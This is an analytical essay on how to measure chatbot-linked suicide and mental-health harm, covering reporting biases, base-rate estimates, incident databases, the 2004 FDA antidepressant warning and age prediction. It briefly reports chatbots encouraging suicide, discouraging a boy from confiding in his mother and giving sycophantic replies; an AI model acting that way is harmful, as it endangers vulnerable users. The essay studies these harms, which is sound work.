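A death linked to a chatbot becomes public only if someone finds the conversations, connects them with the death and is willing to talk about it. A lawsuit also needs a person with the right to sue and a lawyer who will take the case. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path from a harm to a public record as a funnel in which biases multiply. If half of the remaining cases passed each of six steps, only one in 64 would become public. The bigger problem is that some kinds of case are far more likely to become public than others.

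### How a case becomes public

Parents often have access to a child's phone and good reason to search it, as Adam Raine's family did. An adult who lived alone may leave a locked phone that nobody tries to search. A relative who does get into an account is more likely to notice thousands of messages about suicide than one bad conversation among hundreds of ordinary ones. Cases involving minors and heavy users are therefore more likely to be discovered.

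The relatives then have to suspect the chatbot, which is easy if it discussed suicide but much harder if it did harm by slowly replacing sleep or friends. A long psychiatric history also gives relatives and doctors another explanation, so they may never look at the chats. This makes lawsuits and news reports less likely to include people with severe mental illness, who may be among those at highest risk.

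Suicide and psychosis carry a stigma, and many families prefer to keep them private. Cole could tell Austin Gordon's story in such detail partly because his former partner wanted to warn others. But in the United States, usually only close relatives or the estate's representative can sue over a death. Gordon's mother filed the suit over his death, and a mother also brought the suit described in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. If someone dies without close family, there may be nobody who can sue, even if a friend has read every message.

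Lawyers paid out of the damages look for strong evidence and a defendant with money, so they favour cases with long, explicit chat logs against large companies. A few specialist groups bring many of the suits. Tech Justice Law, for example, announced three in a single press release in October 2026. The number of suits therefore depends partly on how many cases these groups can handle.

Reporters prefer sudden and shocking events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that public records under-count slow harms such as growing dependence. It also found that none of the incidents included a child's own account, because each came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform. Harms that resemble a well-known case are also more likely to be reported. After the first widely reported death of a teenager who had confided in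 a chatbot, other parents knew what to look for and reporters knew what to ask.

### Concentration that the filters create or hide

Small advantages at each step can compound into a large one. Suppose chatbots contribute to 100 deaths, ten of minors and 90 of adults, and a minor's case is 1.5 times as likely as an adult's to pass each of six steps. A minor's case would then be about 11 times as likely to pass all six. Minors would account for a tenth of the deaths but more than half of the public cases.

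Harm could look more concentrated among minors and heavy users than it is because of the way cases reach the public. The same process could hide concentration among isolated adults and people with severe mental illness. Nobody has measured how likely each kind of case is to become public, so we can't correct for the bias by reweighting the cases.

### Suicides that would have happened anyway

Public cases also lack a denominator. To judge whether 50 suicides among a chatbot's users are a lot, we need to know how many to expect if the chatbot had no effect.

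WHO estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) gives the corresponding rate as 8.9 per 100,000 people, adjusted for age. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so this rate can't include any effect it has had. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If they died by suicide at the 2021 rate, the expected number would be

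1.2 billion × 8.9 / 100,000 = about 107,000 suicides a year

That is more than 2,000 a week. WHO also thinks there may be more than 20 attempts for each adult suicide, which would mean over two million attempts a year among users.

Some of these people would have talked to ChatGPT about suicide shortly before they died. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If these people were no more likely than other users to show such signs in their last week, about 160 a year would do so. The true rate is surely much higher, and if it were one in ten, the number would be 10,700. Even 160 is well above the number of deaths in the lawsuits described earlier, so coincidence alone could produce that many cases.

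The figure of 107,000 is only a rough guide. UN News (2025) gives regional suicide rates from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa, which would imply 48,000 to 138,000 deaths. Our World in Data's *Suicide rate, 2000 to 2021* notes that many countries under-record suicide because of stigma or the law. The world rate also includes young children, who rarely die by suicide and seldom use chatbots, so the rate among users may be higher. It would be higher still if distressed people are more likely to use ChatGPT. Some of the 1.2 billion may be second accounts.

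None of this shows that ChatGPT is harmless. If it raised or lowered its users' suicide rate by 1%, there would be about 1,070 more or fewer deaths a year, a change nobody would notice in the world total. Coincidence can explain why a conversation about suicide came before a death, but not why a chatbot advised a boy against confiding in his mother. To learn whether bad replies cause deaths, researchers would need to compare deaths among users who discussed suicide and received bad replies with deaths among similar users who received good ones.

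### Incident databases

Several organisations collect public reports of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database, which held 1,460 incidents by 2026, relies on human editors and on volunteers, who mostly submit news articles. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named people had made 84% of its submissions, so its contents depend heavily on what those people read. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger monitor that uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. It groups articles within a four-day window, so a follow-up story a month later may count as a new incident.

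Publicity affects incident counts over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI brings in more reports, which can look like a rise in harm, and that routine incidents may later get less coverage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to correct for this with Google search data and estimates of exposure and reporting delay. But search trends are a crude measure of attention. Searches may surge because harm has really increased, in which case the correction could remove some of that increase.

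The databases also reflect which companies attract attention. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent. ChatGPT's popularity could explain this as easily as its behaviour could. Developers also keep incident records that outsiders can't analyse, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes.

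### A handful of cases and millions of conversations

Mengesha and colleagues try to supply the missing denominator. They begin with a question of the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subject at risk, O the opportunity for harm, R the risk event and T the time period. They give this example: among conversations in which American users seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in how many per year does the chatbot encourage such thoughts or behavior, or fail to discourage them?

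The database counts were hard to interpret. A language model found two matching incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. It estimated that they involved two cases of harm in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries about general patterns, one of which was OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Only six of the 12 incidents were about individual people. The OECD monitor had 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories.

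They also made a separate estimate from public figures. They started with the number of weekly ChatGPT users, counted 18% as American, and scaled up to include other chatbots based on their share of web traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, and multiplied the result by the share of replies that were inadequate in OpenAI's tests.

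| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual cases in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 6 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with inadequate replies | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Inadequate replies per conversation seeking support | 60% | 33% |

The number of individual cases tripled in both databases, even though the estimated risk in each conversation fell by 44%. The estimated total number of inadequate replies rose by about two thirds because many more people were using chatbots.

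The databases contain only about one case for every million inadequate replies, but under-reporting doesn't explain the whole gap. Most of the cases involve a death or other serious harm, whereas the estimate counts inadequate replies, most of which may have had no serious consequences.

### Testing the estimate

The fall from 60% to 33% depends almost entirely on one assumption. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that 60% of ChatGPT's replies were inadequate until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The 60% for 2024 is therefore an input to their calculation rather than a result. They also had no data for early 2024, before GPT-4o came out.

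These percentages come from tests that OpenAI made deliberately hard. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns that error rates on such tests are not representative of average traffic, so the estimates of millions of inadequate replies are probably too high, perhaps by a lot. If the true failure rates were a tenth as high in both years, there would have been 240,000 inadequate replies in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, but the fall per conversation would still be 44%. Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than totals because a bias that stays the same in both years cancels out.

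But the improvement may be smaller than assumed. A fall in the failure rate from 60% to 8% is a cut of 87%, whereas OpenAI reported only 52% fewer undesired answers when clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. As a pessimistic case, suppose the failure rate stayed at 60% until September 2025 and then fell by 52%. If use grew steadily through the year, about 49% of the conversations in 2025 would have had inadequate replies, which is a little under 20% lower than the original rate.

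Applying one company's figures to every chatbot has a limited effect on the result. If ChatGPT had two thirds of the conversations in 2025 and other chatbots did not improve, the overall share of inadequate replies would be about 42%, and the total about 5.1 million. Even if every reply from other chatbots in 2025 had been inadequate, the share would be 56%, slightly below 60%. The direction would change only if the assumptions about ChatGPT, or about 2024, were also wrong.

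The size of the increase in exposure is less certain. Mengesha and colleagues apply the 0.15% from October 2025 to both years, though people may have confided in chatbots less in early 2024. The figure of 243 million weekly users is about 70% of the American population, so it presumably counts people more than once if they use several chatbots. If double counting increased as people tried more products, exposure grew less than threefold. These errors would change the number of inadequate replies but not the share, because the same user counts go into both rows.

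Mengesha and colleagues label the trend "Mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing but harm per exposure is not. They are only moderately confident in this label, giving it a weight of 59% after allowing for errors of roughly a factor of two in harm and 1.5 in exposure. They give 10% to the possibility that harm per conversation was rising, and treat the remaining 32% or so as unclassifiable.

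The label doesn't show who receives the inadequate replies. The overall share is an average, so it could fall while the share for teenagers rose. The framework's "Concentrating" category would not cover this case because it applies only when exposure is falling. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing teenagers and character apps separately. Character.AI had 45 million monthly users in 2025, and OpenAI's figures may not describe those users well.

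### Lessons from drug side effects

Drug regulators have long worked with voluntary reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients, and these reports have many of the same faults. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* explains that voluntary reporting can catch rare reactions that early trials miss, because many more people take a drug after approval, and for longer.

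Most drug side effects go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review that put under-reporting as high as 94%. Even severe reactions can go unreported. Over six years, Canada had 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin blisters and peels away, and the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4%. At one Australian centre, staff reported 72% of severe skin reactions to drugs. At those rates, 100 reports could mean about 140 cases or 2,500, so no single multiplier can turn reports into a true count.

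Publicity can inflate the number of reported harms. *Post-marketing safety concerns with pirfenidone and nintedanib*, a study of two lung drugs, warns that media coverage can lead people to over-report some side effects, and that reports often lack the patient's age or dose. If people reported 5% of cases before a news story and 15% afterwards, reports would triple with no change in the drug's safety. Publicity could similarly explain part of the increase in lawsuits against OpenAI after the Raines sued in August 2025. Public accounts of chatbot harm also often omit the hours of use, which are the equivalent of a drug's dose.

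Regulators therefore treat a cluster of reports as a signal, meaning a reason to investigate, rather than as a rate. One common method compares drugs by the share of their reports that involve a particular side effect. Applied to chatbots, it might show that 30 of 200 reports about one product (15%) involve delusions, compared with 20 of 400 (5%) about all the others. Regulators can calculate this ratio of three without knowing how many people use each product. But a well-known news story linking that product to delusions could produce the same ratio. To find out whether a signal is real, regulators need studies with a comparison group, such as the pooled trials behind the 2004 warning about antidepressants.

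Laws on AI do little to create a similar reporting system for chatbots. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires some reports of serious incidents but does not require authorities to combine or publish them. California's law covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over AI, so it probably would not cover one user's suicide.

### What biased reports can still show

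Developers can use public cases to decide what to test. If several families describe a chatbot that discouraged a suicidal person from talking to relatives, a developer can check whether its current model does the same and, if so, fix the problem without knowing how common it is.

Cases that become public despite being of a kind less likely to do so are especially informative. Cases involving minors are probably more likely to become public, yet six of the seven people at the centre of the suits filed on 6 November 2025 were adults. Most users are adults, so this doesn't show that adults face a higher risk. But if the allegations are true, it is good evidence that serious harm is not confined to teenagers, and for every adult case that becomes public there may be many that do not.

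Verified cases also set a minimum for the number of bad responses, though not for the number of deaths that chatbots caused. If investigators confirm 20 conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide, there were at least 20 such conversations, however biased the search that found them.

Lawsuits can also reveal company records that would otherwise stay private. The Raines' complaint describes how many of Adam's messages OpenAI's systems flagged each week, which no news search could have revealed. In another case, a court could order a company to disclose how many users its systems flagged and what replies those users received. Researchers could use those numbers to begin calculating a rate.

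## The 2004 antidepressant warning for young people

In October 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered drug makers to warn that antidepressants increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and teenagers. Depressed people are prone to suicidal thoughts with or without medication, so the FDA had to separate the effect of the drugs from the effect of the illness, a problem chatbot researchers also face. The FDA largely succeeded for suicidal thoughts and attempts, though not for deaths, and later found that the same drugs seem to reduce suicidal thoughts and behaviour in older people.

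### Deciding what counts as a suicidal event

In 1991 a committee of FDA advisers considered whether fluoxetine (Prozac) increased the risk of suicide and found no clear evidence that it did (Stone, Laughren and colleagues, *Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults*, 2009). In 2003, data from several trials of paroxetine (Paxil) in children suggested that the drug might have led to suicidal thoughts and attempts. Voluntary reports of suicidal side effects were also rising in the United States and Britain, according to *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidality in children and young adults*.

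The FDA asked manufacturers to search their trials of antidepressants in children for similar events, but the companies had labelled these events inconsistently. In one trial, events that suggested suicidal thinking appeared as "emotional lability". Elsewhere, a girl who had slapped herself in the face counted as a suicide attempt. Pooling the data under these labels could have created a false alarm or hidden a real danger.

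The FDA therefore turned to researchers at Columbia University, who developed a common classification. The National Academies lists the classification's four main categories as completed suicide, suicide attempt, preparation for an imminent attempt, and suicidal thoughts. Self-injury without a wish to die, such as cutting to relieve distress, did not count as suicidal.

The companies wrote a short account of each of 427 events, including accidental injuries and overdoses that nobody had considered suicidal. The FDA and the Columbia team then removed the name of the drug, the patient's diagnosis, the company's own label and any sign of whether the patient had taken the drug or a placebo. Nine outside experts classified the accounts. Three of them read each one, and they discussed any disagreements. Because the experts couldn't tell who had taken the drug, their mistakes should have been about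 equally common in both groups. Such mistakes tend to make a real difference look smaller rather than create a false one.

The experts found 26 possibly suicidal events that the companies had labelled as something else. In one, an 11-year-old had held a knife to his wrist and threatened to hurt himself, and the company had recorded this as a worsening of depression. The experts also rejected 45 of the 78 events that the companies had called suicide attempts. The new labels made the FDA's estimate of the risk lower and more precise. To check the experts' work, four FDA reviewers classified a sample of the accounts again and agreed with the experts on 89% of them.

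### The trials in children and teenagers

The pooled analysis, by Hammad, Laughren and Racoosin, covered 24 trials of nine drugs, with more than 4,400 patients who took a drug or a placebo for up to four months. About 4% of patients on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on placebo, according to the FDA's *Suicidality in Children and Adolescents Being Treated With Antidepressant Medications*. Stone and colleagues give the relative risk as 1.95 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98), so the data are compatible with anything from a modest increase to nearly a tripling.

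No single trial was likely to show this. The average trial had about 185 patients. If half of them took the drug, we would expect about four cases in that half and two in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

None of the 4,400 patients killed themselves. By the rule of three, the true suicide rate over the few months of a trial could still have been as high as about 1 in 1,500, so the analysis couldn't show whether antidepressants cause suicides. The FDA based its warning on suicidal thoughts and attempts, which are common enough to measure in trials.

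The size of the increase is still in dispute. Another analysis, cited in *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants*, used different statistical methods and found rates of 3% and 2%. *Risk of Suicidal Behaviors and Antidepressant Exposure Among Children and Adolescents* describes a later review of trials that put the relative risk at 1.58, and several other reviews that found no statistically significant increase except with one drug, venlafaxine. Trials usually exclude suicidal patients, so they provide little evidence about the young people doctors worry about most.

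The drug may also have made patients more likely to report suicidal thoughts without making them more likely to have them. The trials relied on what patients happened to mention. Patients on the drug may have seen doctors more often because of other side effects, or felt well enough to talk about thoughts they had previously kept to themselves.

The FDA's advisers voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning, the strongest measure short of a ban, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Orders Black Box Warning on Antidepressants’ Suicide Risks for Children*. Critics thought the FDA had been slow. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *BLACK BOX WARNING TO BE REQUIRED ON ALL ANTIDEPRESSANTS CONCERNING SUICIDE RISK* (2004) noted that British regulators had warned doctors ten months earlier against giving the drugs to children, and that an FDA scientist had recommended a public warning eight months earlier.

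The warning let doctors keep prescribing antidepressants to young people, but told them to weigh the risk against the patient's need and to watch new patients closely. It also advised families to watch these patients.

### Opposite effects at different ages

The advisers also asked the FDA to examine data on adults. Stone and colleagues obtained records of 99,231 people in 372 trials. Most of the trials were unpublished, and the published reports seldom mentioned suicidal events. People who took antidepressants for non-psychiatric conditions almost never had such events, so the detailed analysis covers the 77,207 people in the 295 psychiatric trials.

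Overall, antidepressants seemed slightly protective. When Stone and colleagues divided the patients by age, the result looked very different:

| Age | Cases per 1,000 on antidepressants | Cases per 1,000 on placebo | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 13.4 | 8.0 | 1.62 (0.97 to 2.71) |
| 25 to 64 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 0.79 (0.64 to 0.98) |
| 65 and over | 3.1 | 10.0 | 0.37 (0.18 to 0.76) |
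| All ages | 6.3 | 7.3 | 0.83 (0.69 to 1.00) |

A case here is a patient with suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The interval for people under 25 just includes 1, so on this measure alone the increase could be due to chance. For suicidal behaviour alone, the odds ratio was 2.30 for people under 25 (1.04 to 5.09), 1.03 for those aged 25 to 64, and 0.06 for those 65 and over. The ratio for the oldest group is based on only eight patients, one on an antidepressant and seven on placebo. The paper's abstract gives 0.87 for the middle group, but that is the figure for everyone aged 25 and over.

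Several things make the age pattern believable despite these small numbers. Stone and colleagues had planned to examine young adults because of the results in children, so they did not choose the group after seeing a high rate. The odds ratio also fell steadily, by about 2.6% per year of age. Greater willingness to report suicidal thoughts can't easily explain why the increase appeared only in the young, or why it was larger for behaviour than for thoughts.

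The overall figure didn't show these age differences because the effects in the youngest and oldest patients cancelled out. After adjustment for differences between trials, antidepressants added about 5.3 cases per 1,000 people under 25 and prevented about 6.3 per 1,000 people aged 65 and over. The younger group made up 9.6% of patients and the older group 8.2%, so they contributed +0.51 and −0.52 per 1,000 to the overall result. The overall result therefore mostly reflected the small benefit in the middle group.

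The overall estimate depended on the patients' ages. Antidepressants prevented about two cases per 1,000 among patients aged 25 and over. If more than about 27% of the patients had been under 25, the drugs would have increased the number of cases overall, even with the same effects in each age group. Stone and colleagues therefore warn against applying the overall estimate to other populations. A chatbot's average effect could likewise change from harmful to helpful just because more older people signed up.

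The trials also show that an apparent concentration of harm can come partly from the illness. Among patients on antidepressants, people under 25 accounted for 31% of those with suicidal behaviour, about three times their share of the patients. On placebo they accounted for 16%, so they were over-represented even without the drug. Without the placebo group, a reader might have blamed the drug for the whole excess. Studies of harm among chatbot users usually report only the equivalent of the 31% figure.

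Age was also a very rough guide to who would be harmed. Nearly 99% of the patients under 25 on antidepressants had no recorded suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and the drugs caused about one additional case for every 190 people treated. Stone and colleagues suggest that antidepressants may have two effects, causing suicidal thoughts in some patients while relieving the depression that causes them in others. This would explain why the largest increase was among young people with psychiatric disorders other than depression, who had less to gain from treatment. It would also mean that the average for an age group hides opposite effects, as the average for all adults does.

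### The extension to young adults

In May 2007 the FDA proposed extending the warning to people aged 18 to 24, mainly for the first month or two of treatment. According to the FDA's *New Warnings Proposed for Antidepressants*, the new label would also state that trials had not shown an increased risk in people over 24, and that the risk fell in people aged 65 and over.

The FDA's advisers worried that the earlier warning might be putting people off treatment, so they asked for a statement that depression is itself a serious illness and a strong predictor of suicide. The statement was added to the boxed warning, and some experts called the addition precedent-setting, according to Psychiatric News' *Suicidality Warning to Be Extended to Young Adults*.

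### Whether the warning did more harm than good

Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, argue that the warning backfired. They found 34 studies of outcomes after the FDA's warnings, which began with an advisory in 2003, and kept the 11 whose designs best guarded against bias. Several of these found significant falls in mental health care, followed by marked increases in suicide deaths and in poisonings with psychiatric drugs. Only one study checked whether doctors monitored patients more closely, which was the purpose of the warning, and it found no increase in monitoring.

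The review urges caution on that last point because there is so little research, HMP Global Learning Network reports. But Soumerai considers the overall pattern too consistent to be a coincidence. Patient Care Online (2024) quotes him recommending that the FDA move the boxed warning into the list of routine warnings or consider removing it.

The fall in care is the better-established part of this argument. Prescribing fell within two years in the United States and some European countries. Records of 55 million members of American health plans show sudden, large drops in diagnoses of depression, even among adults far older than the ages the warning covered. Some doctors and patients seem to have thought the warning was about antidepressants in general, not just their use by young people.

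But a warning doesn't always have this effect. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* found that use of SSRIs, the class of antidepressants that includes Prozac and Paxil, rose in Britain after both rounds of warnings and fell only slightly in the Netherlands.

It is much harder to show that the fall in care caused suicides. In an article carried by the news site RiverBender, critics of the warning put the toll at almost 6,000 extra suicide deaths from 2005 to 2010. Any such estimate depends on a forecast of how many people would have died without the warning. Suppose that youth suicides in some country fell by 20 a year until they reached 1,000, then stayed there for five years after a warning. Extending the earlier decline gives a forecast of 980 deaths in the first year and 900 in the fifth. An estimate based on that forecast would attribute 300 extra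 deaths to the warning, although the annual number never rose. If the decline was about to end anyway, the warning caused none of them.

The critics reply that suicide increased much less among older adults, whose depression the warning did not cover. The comparison is sensible because a recession or a change in how coroners record deaths might affect both groups. But depression diagnoses fell among older adults too. If older adults also lost care but their suicides rose less, something other than lost care may have driven the increase among the young. It is also possible that lost care is more dangerous for young people, and we can't tell from this comparison which explanation is right.

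Soumerai also worked on an earlier study of insurance claims from 11 American health plans between 2000 and 2010. It found that after the warnings, antidepressant use fell among young people and poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose, but completed suicides did not change. Poisonings are an imperfect proxy for suicide attempts in this research because they include accidents and exclude attempts by other methods. Still, fewer prescriptions should have left fewer pills at home to overdose on, which makes an increase harder to dismiss.

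Defenders of the warning say its critics use weak evidence to dispute strong evidence. *Duty to Warn* argues that the randomised trials justify the warning. It adds that psychotherapy increased afterwards and that antidepressant use returned to its earlier level within five years. If antidepressant use did recover, low use can't explain why youth suicide kept rising after 2010.

Whitely, Raven and Jureidini (2020), in *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians*, add that opponents of the warning cited ecological studies misleadingly. These studies compare prescribing and suicide across whole populations, so they can't show whether the people who died had gone without treatment. Stone and colleagues make a similar point about studies that link higher antidepressant use to fewer suicides, since prosperity or better mental health services could cause both.

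Both sides may be partly right. Antidepressants could cause suicidal thoughts in some young patients early in treatment, while the warning may have led others to go without treatment that would have helped them. Randomised trials support the first claim. There is good evidence that people received less care after the warning, but much weaker evidence that more of them died as a result.

In 2026, regulators and psychiatrists were still arguing about how to describe the risk. On 15 October, the British medicines regulator, MHRA (2026), announced a new boxed warning in patient leaflets that directs readers to the information on suicidal thoughts and behaviour. It expects drug makers to add a card in or on the box, and says the aim is "not to discourage use". That month, the psychiatrists Dawson and Pies argued in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*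 (2026) that the evidence points towards protection in adults and no increase in completed suicide among the young. They also corrected the US health secretary, who had wrongly told Congress that the boxed warning covers homicidal behaviour.

### What the FDA had that chatbot researchers lack

The FDA could find the age effect because it had randomised placebo-controlled trials, each patient's age, a single definition of a suicidal event and pooled records from many companies. Chatbot researchers have at most some of these.

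The few randomised trials of chatbots are small, and the one by OpenAI and MIT had no group without a chatbot.

Drug trials record every participant's age, but in chat logs age is often missing or unreliable. Without age data, the FDA would have had only the last row of the table, in which antidepressants look mildly protective.

Chatbot researchers also define harm in so many ways that nobody can add their counts together. The Columbia experts agreed unanimously on 86% of events before any discussion, partly because they had precise definitions and training. A shared classification of chatbot harms would cost little compared with a trial, and researchers could apply it to old data, as the FDA did.

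The FDA's access to data is the hardest thing to copy. American law requires companies to submit trials of unlicensed drugs to the FDA before they begin. The FDA therefore had a record of virtually every company trial on people in the United States, including unpublished ones, and could check whether a company had left any out. No regulator seems to have a similar list of chatbot companies' experiments on their users. OpenAI tested the sycophantic version of GPT-4o on users before releasing it, but outsiders know about the test only because the company described it.

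Researchers who used suicidal thoughts as their outcome could get enough participants by pooling several trials of moderate size. Detecting a difference between 2% and 4% takes only about 1,140 people in each group, while detecting a doubling of a rare psychiatric crisis would take hundreds of thousands. The pooled trials would measure a marker of harm rather than deaths, but the FDA had to accept the same limitation.

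### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

The FDA could combine paediatric trials that companies had run over two decades because a given dose of fluoxetine was the same treatment throughout. But a chatbot may change several times during a single trial, and by the time researchers had pooled enough trials to find an effect in teenagers, the models they had tested might no longer be available. If the researchers had separately randomised features such as memory or a tendency to agree, the results would still apply to later models that share those features.

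Even on a single day, two people using the same chatbot receive different treatments because its replies depend on what each person writes. A user with paranoid beliefs may get conversations that no other user gets. A drug trial's protocol limits how much patients take, but a chatbot user who feels worse can talk for longer, so heavy use isn't equivalent to a high dose.

Antidepressants also reach patients through a doctor, so the FDA could address its warning to someone who knew the patient's age and history, could weigh the risk against the need for treatment, and could see the patient again within days. It asked pharmacists to hand out a guide with each prescription and asked families to watch the patient daily. Most chatbots have no such intermediary. A 15-year-old can start using one without telling anyone. A warning on the screen would reach only the person in distress, who may be the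 least able to act on it.

Because chatbots have no prescriber, a warning about them could also backfire differently. After 2004, some young people probably went without antidepressants because a doctor or parent became cautious. A warning about chatbots might instead lead a teenager to switch from a well-tested assistant to a companion app with fewer safeguards, or to no support at all. Whether that would be a loss depends on how much the chatbot was helping. Fluoxetine had shown some benefit in trials with depressed young people, but no trial described here has established that a general-purpose chatbot helps a suicidal teenager.

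## Identifying minors and users in crisis

The FDA could compare young patients with older ones because drug trials record everyone's age. A chatbot company that wants to measure the rate of harm among minors or people in crisis first has to identify which users are in each group. Misclassifying users changes the measured rates for both the group and everyone else.

### How companies establish a user's age

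The easiest way to identify minors is to ask users their age. Character.AI's records showed more than 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025, and about 10% of them had a declared age under 18. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports these figures from a court notice by a coalition of state attorneys general. The states argue that the company didn't check ages adequately and so probably classified many minors' data as adult data.

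A company can also predict age from behaviour. OpenAI began doing this for ChatGPT in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), its model considers how long an account has existed, when the person is active, how they use ChatGPT and the age they gave. OpenAI's later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics people talk about as a signal. If the prediction is uncertain, OpenAI gives the user the more restricted teenage version. *Age Assurance Update FAQ*, from the messaging service Discord, describes a system that uses account signals but doesn't read messages.

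Two other methods require more from the user. Software can estimate age from a live selfie, though it will be less reliable for people close to the age limit, because 17- and 18-year-olds look much alike. An identity check reads the date of birth on a government document and compares the photograph with the person's face. OpenAI uses an outside company, Persona, for both.

Character.AI introduced its own age checks in late 2025. Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that the company announced them together with a ban on open-ended chats for users under 18. PiunikaWeb (2025) found that the checks at first applied only in the United States. The states complain that the ban protects only the minors whom Character.AI correctly identifies, and that a new owner could drop the ban.

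NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* argues that chatbot companies need some form of age assurance to comply with the UK's Online Safety Act and California's SB 243. Colorado gives platforms extra duties if they know, or wilfully disregard, that a user is under 18. Without the wilful disregard clause, a company could avoid those duties by not finding out users' ages. Age rules can affect many people. Under Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media, which doesn't cover chatbots in general, Meta blocked more than 750,000 accounts, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

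### How often age prediction fails

Companies rarely publish error rates. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system at one point classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. At that rate, the system would misclassify about 12 million of the around 100 million teenagers who use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI replied that its system meets industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

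An outside test suggests that the system can miss obvious cases. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then wrote about 1,000 messages over seven days about puberty, middle-school homework and summer camps. They also told ChatGPT that they were 13. It acknowledged this in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teenage version. The test covered only a few accounts, all of them new. The model uses the age of an account as a signal, so it might have flagged them after a few months, but that could be too late for a 13-year-old in crisis.

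TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that ChatGPT also placed some adults in its teenage version, and that they worried about how getting out would affect their privacy. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how often this happens.

OpenAI's appeal process mainly corrects cases where an adult was labelled as a minor. Adults in the teenage version of ChatGPT have a reason to verify their age by sending Persona a selfie, but minors in the adult version have good reason not to report the mistake. ChatGPT also doesn't show the option to verify in the age settings of accounts it already treats as adult. Over time, appeals should therefore move many adults out of the group labelled as minors but leave mislabelled minors in the adult group.

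### What misfiled users do to both rates

Suppose 100,000 minors and 900,000 adults use a chatbot. In a year, 30 in every 10,000 minors and 10 in every 10,000 adults come to serious harm. The company misclassifies 12% of the minors as adults and 5% of the adults as minors.

Because there are so many adults, the 5% error puts 45,000 of them in the group labelled as minors. The group also contains 88,000 minors, so about a third of its members are adults. The table shows the rates the company would measure. In the middle column, minors mislabelled as adults face the same risk as other minors. In the last column, they face a risk of 90 in 10,000, but the total harm among minors is unchanged.

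| | True rates | Measured, random errors | Measured, riskier minors misfiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per 10,000 minors | 30 | 23.2 | 17.8 |
| Harm per 10,000 adults | 10 | 10.3 | 11.1 |
| Ratio | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

The last column may be closer to reality. A teenager who lied about their age to get fewer restrictions may differ from one who didn't. A model that uses the time of day may also classify someone who chats until three in the morning as an adult.

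The age label also determines which version of the chatbot a user gets. If the teenage version works, it will reduce harm to the minors who receive it, but not to minors mislabeled as adults. The company will count any harm to them as harm to adults, so its measured rate of harm to minors could look excellent.

A company that relies on declared age alone will mostly err by classifying minors as adults, since few adults pretend to be children. If half of minors claim to be adults, the rate of harm among declared minors might still be about right, but the company would count only about half of the minors who were harmed.

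A company could estimate both error rates by asking a random sample of users to verify their ages, then use them to correct the two groups' rates. But minors who had lied about their age would be the most likely to refuse.

### How a crisis classifier works

To find users in crisis, a company first has to define what it is looking for. OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, and asks mental health experts to review them. The guides describe the signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thinking or unhealthy attachment, and good and bad replies to each. The mental health guide also covers isolated delusions, which it treats as less severe than psychosis or mania.

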